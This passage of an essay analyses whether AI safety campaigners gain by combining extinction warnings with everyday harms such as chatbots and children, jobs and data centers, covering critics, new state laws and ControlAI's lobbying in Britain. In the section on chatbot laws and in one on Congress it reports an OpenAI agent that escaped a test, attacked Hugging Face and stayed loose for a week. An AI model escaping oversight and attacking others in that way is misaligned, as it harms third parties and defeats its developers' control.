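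The order of events also doesn't show that the Seismic Foundation's advice caused the 2026 campaigns. The Future of Life Institute had already listed economic worries beside extinction in October, before the paper came out, and experienced campaigners would know without reading it that people care about their children.

### What the critics say

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng accuses some organizations of surveying the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI" (Ng, 2026). He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a large study by a British group, evidently Social Change Lab's trial, and predicts a flood of messages about warfare and the environment.

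Ng fears that such messages will lead to bad laws. He compares the messages to oil companies' efforts to make people fear nuclear power, and he blames those efforts for millions of premature deaths from air pollution. He also argues that data centers are far better for the environment than the public thinks, and that some businesses blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause.

The lab's funding application supports part of Ng's claim, because it shows that the lab set out to learn which warnings move people so that AI safety campaigners could use the results. But Ng doesn't name a group that used the results to say something it didn't believe. The trial took place in March 2026, so it can't explain concern in 2025. His point about layoffs also weakens the charge against campaigners, because if employers exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, some of the fear about jobs comes from employers.

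Ng reasonably suggests asking whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes whatever will sway people at the moment. Humans in Control does fairly well by this standard because it tells people about both kinds of risk. Protect What's Human does less well because its launch announcement left out the danger its sponsor is best known for.

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has been making a similar case since before 2025, when she criticized two groups for testing which descriptions of AI most alarmed different audiences. According to Ben's Bites' summary of her argument, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Those tests were meant to make warnings about extinction more persuasive, so they aren't evidence that advocates were turning to jobs or electricity.

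By 2026 she had written, in a post listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, that a new study revealed "an important shift in AI doomers' messaging" after years of failed extinction warnings. Ng credits her newsletter for the study he cites, so the two critics aren't independent sources.

Weiss-Blatt gives more specific evidence about a documentary, *The AI Doc*. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she reports that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder appears prominently in the film. The grant was partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk. She also says the film ends by recruiting viewers into the center's movement, which uses content from the institute and has Humans First as a partner.

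This is good evidence that the groups coordinated. But the phrase about messaging, as Weiss-Blatt quotes it, refers to people who already worry about catastrophe and doesn't mention jobs, children or energy. The film contains warnings about both catastrophe and everyday harms, including a claim that data centers could leave people without drinking water, which Weiss-Blatt calls highly misleading. That claim came from the journalist Karen Hao, whom she groups with the film's voices on AI ethics, not with its "doomers". The film didn't reach theaters until March 2026.

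### What advocates could say in reply

People can sincerely worry about several things at once. In the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that society had to deal with alongside extinction. This was years before the message tests of 2025 and 2026, so those tests can't have prompted him to include these risks. Still, someone who sincerely cares about children can also talk about them more because it persuades people.

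Message testing is also an ordinary part of campaigning. *UK Compass*, a British study of voters' views on AI, had people rate the persuasiveness of five policy messages as they heard them. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported on the AI industry's own plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in favor of federal rather than state regulation. A related industry super PAC network claims to have raised $140 million, more than seventeen times the maximum budget of Protect What's Human. Testing a message doesn't make it false, though the fact that both sides campaign doesn't excuse misleading advertisements by either.

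The best reply is that other people raised these grievances first. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly to protect their work from AI. Megan Garcia sued an AI chatbot company over her son's death, the first such lawsuit in the country, well before she supported the institute's campaign. Fox News describes a coalition of conservative family groups that grew out of earlier fights over online child safety and planned to spend at least $10 million in a year on behalf of parents and workers.

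Opposition to data centers also has separate origins. In *A history of the data center panic*, Masley traces it to environmental critics of AI who were active before ChatGPT's release. Masley considers AI risk real and serious but doubts that local opposition to data centers will help reduce it, so not everyone who fears AI risk wants to use the issue. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 800 community groups organizing against data centers in 49 states. They object to bills, noise, water use and planning decisions rather than to AI in the abstract. The essay urges AI safety advocates to learn from these groups, which suggests that advocates did not create them.

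The groups started independently, but some later worked together. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told The Verge that her union and the Future of Life Institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". By 2026, she had spent months talking to Tegmark and helping to draft the declaration. The Institute for Family Studies supported the declaration and had a representative on the conservative coalition's policy council.

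## Whether combining the causes helps to limit superintelligence

By late 2026, everyday worries about AI had led to new laws on chatbots and children, but those laws would do little to stop a company from building superintelligence. California's law came closest, requiring the kind of audits advocates had hoped for, but only to protect children. Laws on the most powerful AI systems mostly came about separately. In Britain, campaigners won over more than a hundred legislators by talking directly about extinction.

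### How spillover should work

Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper, discovers that her teenage son confides in a chatbot every night. The spillover to catastrophic risk that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for would then take four steps:

1. Dana and many other parents demand action, and AI becomes more important to voters.
2. Politicians who want those votes pass a law.
3. The law goes beyond banning whatever upset the parents. It makes companies test their systems before release, submit to independent audits, report serious incidents and pay for the harm they cause.
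4. The same rules restrain more dangerous systems, or legislators extend them to do so.

The last step depends on governments getting better at regulating AI. A regulator that checks chatbots for risks to children will have hired technical staff and learned how to get information from AI companies. Telling it to also look for signs that a system could escape human control should be easier than creating a new regulator during a crisis.

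Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, or provoke opponents into dismissing AI risk as a moral panic. A plan can be plausible at every step and still probably fail. For illustration, if each step of this plan had a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole plan would have only a 13% chance of working (0.6⁴).

### What a chatbot law would restrain

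California is a good test because its law grew out of teenage suicide, the example that Trippenbach and colleagues had used. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026, ten months after their paper.

The law goes beyond age limits by requiring companies to assess the risks of new chatbot products before releasing them, according to Brinsa's *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (2026). Companies must also publish yearly child-safety assessments and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in late October, is narrower. It bans twelve categories of unsafe features for minors, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

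The table sorts the main provisions of both laws by whether they would restrain a company that was building superintelligence.

| Provision | State | Effect on a developer of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | California | Partial: covers only risks to children, and only products the company plans to release |
| Independent audits | California | Partial: auditors would need new instructions and skills |
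| Published yearly assessments | California | Partial: outsiders learn about child safety, not about dangerous abilities |
| Public website for complaints | New York | Very little: users can't report what happens inside a lab |
| Penalties of up to $25,000 | New York | Very little: too small to deter a large AI company |
| Age checks, or protections for minors applied to everyone | California | None |
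| Bans on chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency or encourage self-harm | New York | None |

The biggest gap is that the most useful rule applies before release, because a superintelligence could be dangerous while its developer was still training or testing it. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test that summer and attacked another company, Hugging Face, was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI realized. A rule about finished products would not have prevented that, but Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would have a federal agency monitor advanced systems at every stage of their development.

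Audits have a similar problem, because auditors check what the law tells them to check. A chatbot could pass every test about self-harm and still be able to break into a power company's network. Liability, another rule that Trippenbach and colleagues favor, works only if people survive to sue, though it could still make companies more careful about smaller disasters.

California therefore completed the third step but not the fourth. That is further than a skeptic might have expected, and legislators could still widen the law. Britain's Online Safety Act is a partial precedent. It followed the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on social media, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. But adding another product that could harm people online is a much smaller change than moving from child safety to preventing human extinction.

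### Laws on the most powerful systems

Some states have regulated catastrophic risk directly. In 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots and a separate one, SB 53, on the most powerful AI models. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It did not develop from the chatbot law, though worry about children may have made legislators more willing to pass both.

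New York passed its own law on powerful models that December. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law requiring yearly independent audits of the developers of the most powerful models, two months before California required audits to protect children. If child safety had led the way, California's requirement should have come first. None of these laws prohibits companies from building superintelligence.

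An incident involving a dangerous AI system seems to have mattered more in Congress than everyday harms. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a letter in which Senator Josh Hawley asked 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face and called OpenAI's test "reckless". Hawley had also sponsored a bill to ban AI companions for minors. His concern for children may have spilled over into an interest in systems that escape control. Or perhaps he distrusts technology companies and would have pursued both issues anyway.

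### The argument over a mass movement

Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would make good policy less likely. Leicht thinks complicated ideas about losing control of AI can't attract enough people by themselves, so organizers would have to recruit people who care about jobs, the environment or inequality. Those recruits would want fixed demands, but the most useful demands keep changing with the technology. A movement formed to call for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be campaigning for something unworkable.

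Movements can change their demands if they can show progress. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, and so justify moving from seat belts to speed limits. AI campaigners can't show that the risk of extinction is falling, so Leicht expects easier causes to take over the movement, and politicians to satisfy it with popular rules that do little for safety.

Leicht also worries that organizing public support would make it look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so partly because the opposition was clearly genuine. If AI safety groups had spent the previous year building a movement, the industry could have dismissed that opposition as the groups' work.

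Alex McCoy of Humans First gave the best reply when he told Transformer in April 2026 that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that whoever is organized will shape the result. Staying out wouldn't keep the debate calm, because Democrats and Republicans moved apart on AI without a mass safety movement pushing them, and local groups made data centers an election issue on their own.

Transformer adds that people who warn about extinction would lose little by campaigning alongside people with other worries about AI, because the public already ranks extinction last among its AI concerns. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI drew a couple of hundred people at most. The article, written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house that April, also argues that a broad movement would give angry people a peaceful outlet. That's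 possible, but one attack is very little evidence about what prevents violence.

It is less clear what a broad movement would agree on. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, people fighting a local data center and researchers who study superintelligence. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests concentrated power as a shared concern. People could unite against a few companies having too much power, but might then be content with superintelligence if the government owned it.

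Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement focused narrowly on AI safety would be a mistake, but they disagree about whether anyone should tie the different causes together. Leicht favors groups with one clear cause, such as Encode, a youth organization that has campaigned for laws on child sexual abuse material. California's law is weak evidence for Leicht's view, because it shows that a campaign about a single harm can win audits without mentioning superintelligence.

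Leicht's view may be tested soon. In a 2026 interview with Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, he predicted that politicians would stay fairly quiet until after the midterms, then decide they couldn't face another election having done nothing about AI.

### Whether recruits change their minds

Combining the causes would help more if people who joined because they worried about jobs or children later came to fear extinction too. One PauseAI organizer used to expect this, just as some people go vegan for the environment and later accept the moral arguments. After about a year at PauseAI, the organizer no longer expected it. A Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI had shared PauseAI's material but got no response, and campaigns about copyright had attracted little attention. The organizer now thinks extinction should be prominent in everything PauseAI does. For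 example, when PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, the signs, the speeches and a comedy sketch all mentioned extinction.

This is decent evidence that recruiting people through other causes is hard. It is much weaker evidence on whether recruits change their minds, because PauseAI hardly recruited any. Copyright may also have been a poor choice of cause, and Seismic's message test didn't include it. By February 2026, PauseAI was marching through London beside groups with other concerns.

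A volunteer for Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supported AI safety rules, had more success in the spring of 2026. About nine in ten voters who stopped to talk had a full conversation about AI, a rate the volunteer had never seen with any other issue in roughly 160 hours of canvassing. Many were open to the idea that humans could lose control of AI.

The people the canvasser spoke to may not have meant the same thing by "losing control" as the canvasser did, though. A skeptic replied that most people take it to mean companies, employers and governments using AI on them without asking, as the Extinction Rebellion volunteer at the London march did. The canvasser admitted that they hadn't asked anyone whether they ranked extinction above unemployment. They had also spoken only to people who chose to stop, in a heavily college-educated district.

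That ambiguity helps a coalition as long as the coalition demands something like safety testing, which people can support for either reason. A demand to stop AI development would be harder to unite behind. The canvasser expects that a complete stop would now cause a recession, which would divide people who fear for their jobs from people who fear for their lives.

No experiment has followed people recruited through concern about everyday harms to see whether they come to support limits on superintelligence. The closest evidence is Social Change Lab's finding that reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction, but warfare is not an everyday harm.

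### When people get what they asked for

Even a successful campaign could end too early to limit superintelligence. Dana may feel that she has won if the chatbot company blocks her son's account, and stop writing to her representative. A town that keeps out a data center has solved its own problem, but the company can still build in the next county.

Local bans can have a large combined effect, however. By one count, community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data center construction in 2025. Of all the remedies for everyday harms, blocking data centers does the most to limit superintelligence directly, because companies need them to train more powerful AI. But companies can build where there is less opposition, and blocking new data centers doesn't limit how they use the chips they already have.

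Supporters could also feel misled. If someone signs a petition about chatbots and later learns that its sponsor mainly wants to stop superintelligence, they may trust the group less, and so may their representative. No one has measured how often this happens. Groups can guard against it by disclosing their main goal at the start, as Humans in Control does.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety advocates lose credibility with people who don't already agree with them when they bring in unrelated politics, such as immigration or the Middle East. Data centers are a harder case, because limiting computing power is one of the policies the essay presents as essential. An advocate can honestly oppose a data center out of fear of superintelligence, but should probably admit that water use isn't the reason.

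### Why extinction worked with legislators

In Britain, ControlAI put extinction in the first sentence of the statement it asked legislators to support. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls that the staffers and members of Parliament (MPs) who first saw it all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing that word. By May 2026, 125 legislators had signed, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About three members of staff did most of the work, and 48.5% of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters agreed to sign. (The numbers come largely from ControlAI, and lgonza belongs to a group that works with it.)

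This doesn't show that legislators are more receptive to the idea than the public. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, a larger share than ControlAI persuaded in its meetings. Extinction warnings fail with the public when researchers ask people to rank extinction against other worries or to act on the warnings. A legislator who signs a statement hasn't ranked extinction above the cost of living either. Signing in public takes more courage than answering an anonymous poll, but politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than most. The signatories made up about 9% of all parliamentarians.

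The same message might still do more in Parliament, because a legislator in a meeting can ask questions until the danger makes sense, whereas people in Seismic's test saw only a short message. Legislators can also do much more about the danger than Dana can. One interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and García Martínez has since tried to suggest next steps earlier in the conversation.

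It also helps that politicians are few enough to meet in person. Three people can meet 160 of them, but not millions of voters. García Martínez found the first few supporters the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 politicians had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and the campaign spread more easily.

Trippenbach and colleagues call mobilizing the public around everyday harms "necessary", but ControlAI's experience suggests this is too strong, at least for winning legislators' support. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits the emails with only about 5 to 10 signatures.

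Other concerns did play some part. García Martínez says that sexualized deepfakes led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate and look into AI more deeply. Supporters also added their own causes. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign with ControlAI, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in British AI, a goal that fits awkwardly with a campaign against superintelligence. Leicht's worry about other causes taking over may therefore apply to legislators as well as mass movements.

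The campaign has produced a bill but no law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on September 8, 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill, which would ban superintelligence, create criminal offenses and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual members rather than the government very rarely become law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, and that the government refused. By May, 93 MPs and peers had signed ControlAI's milder statement, so some of them may have been unwilling to support an outright ban.

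ControlAI had mostly met legislators who were not in the government. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers control which bills get time in Parliament, and pressure from voters might do more to move them because they need to win elections. But that pressure would help Sobel's bill only if voters who are angry about chatbots or electricity also demanded a ban on superintelligence.
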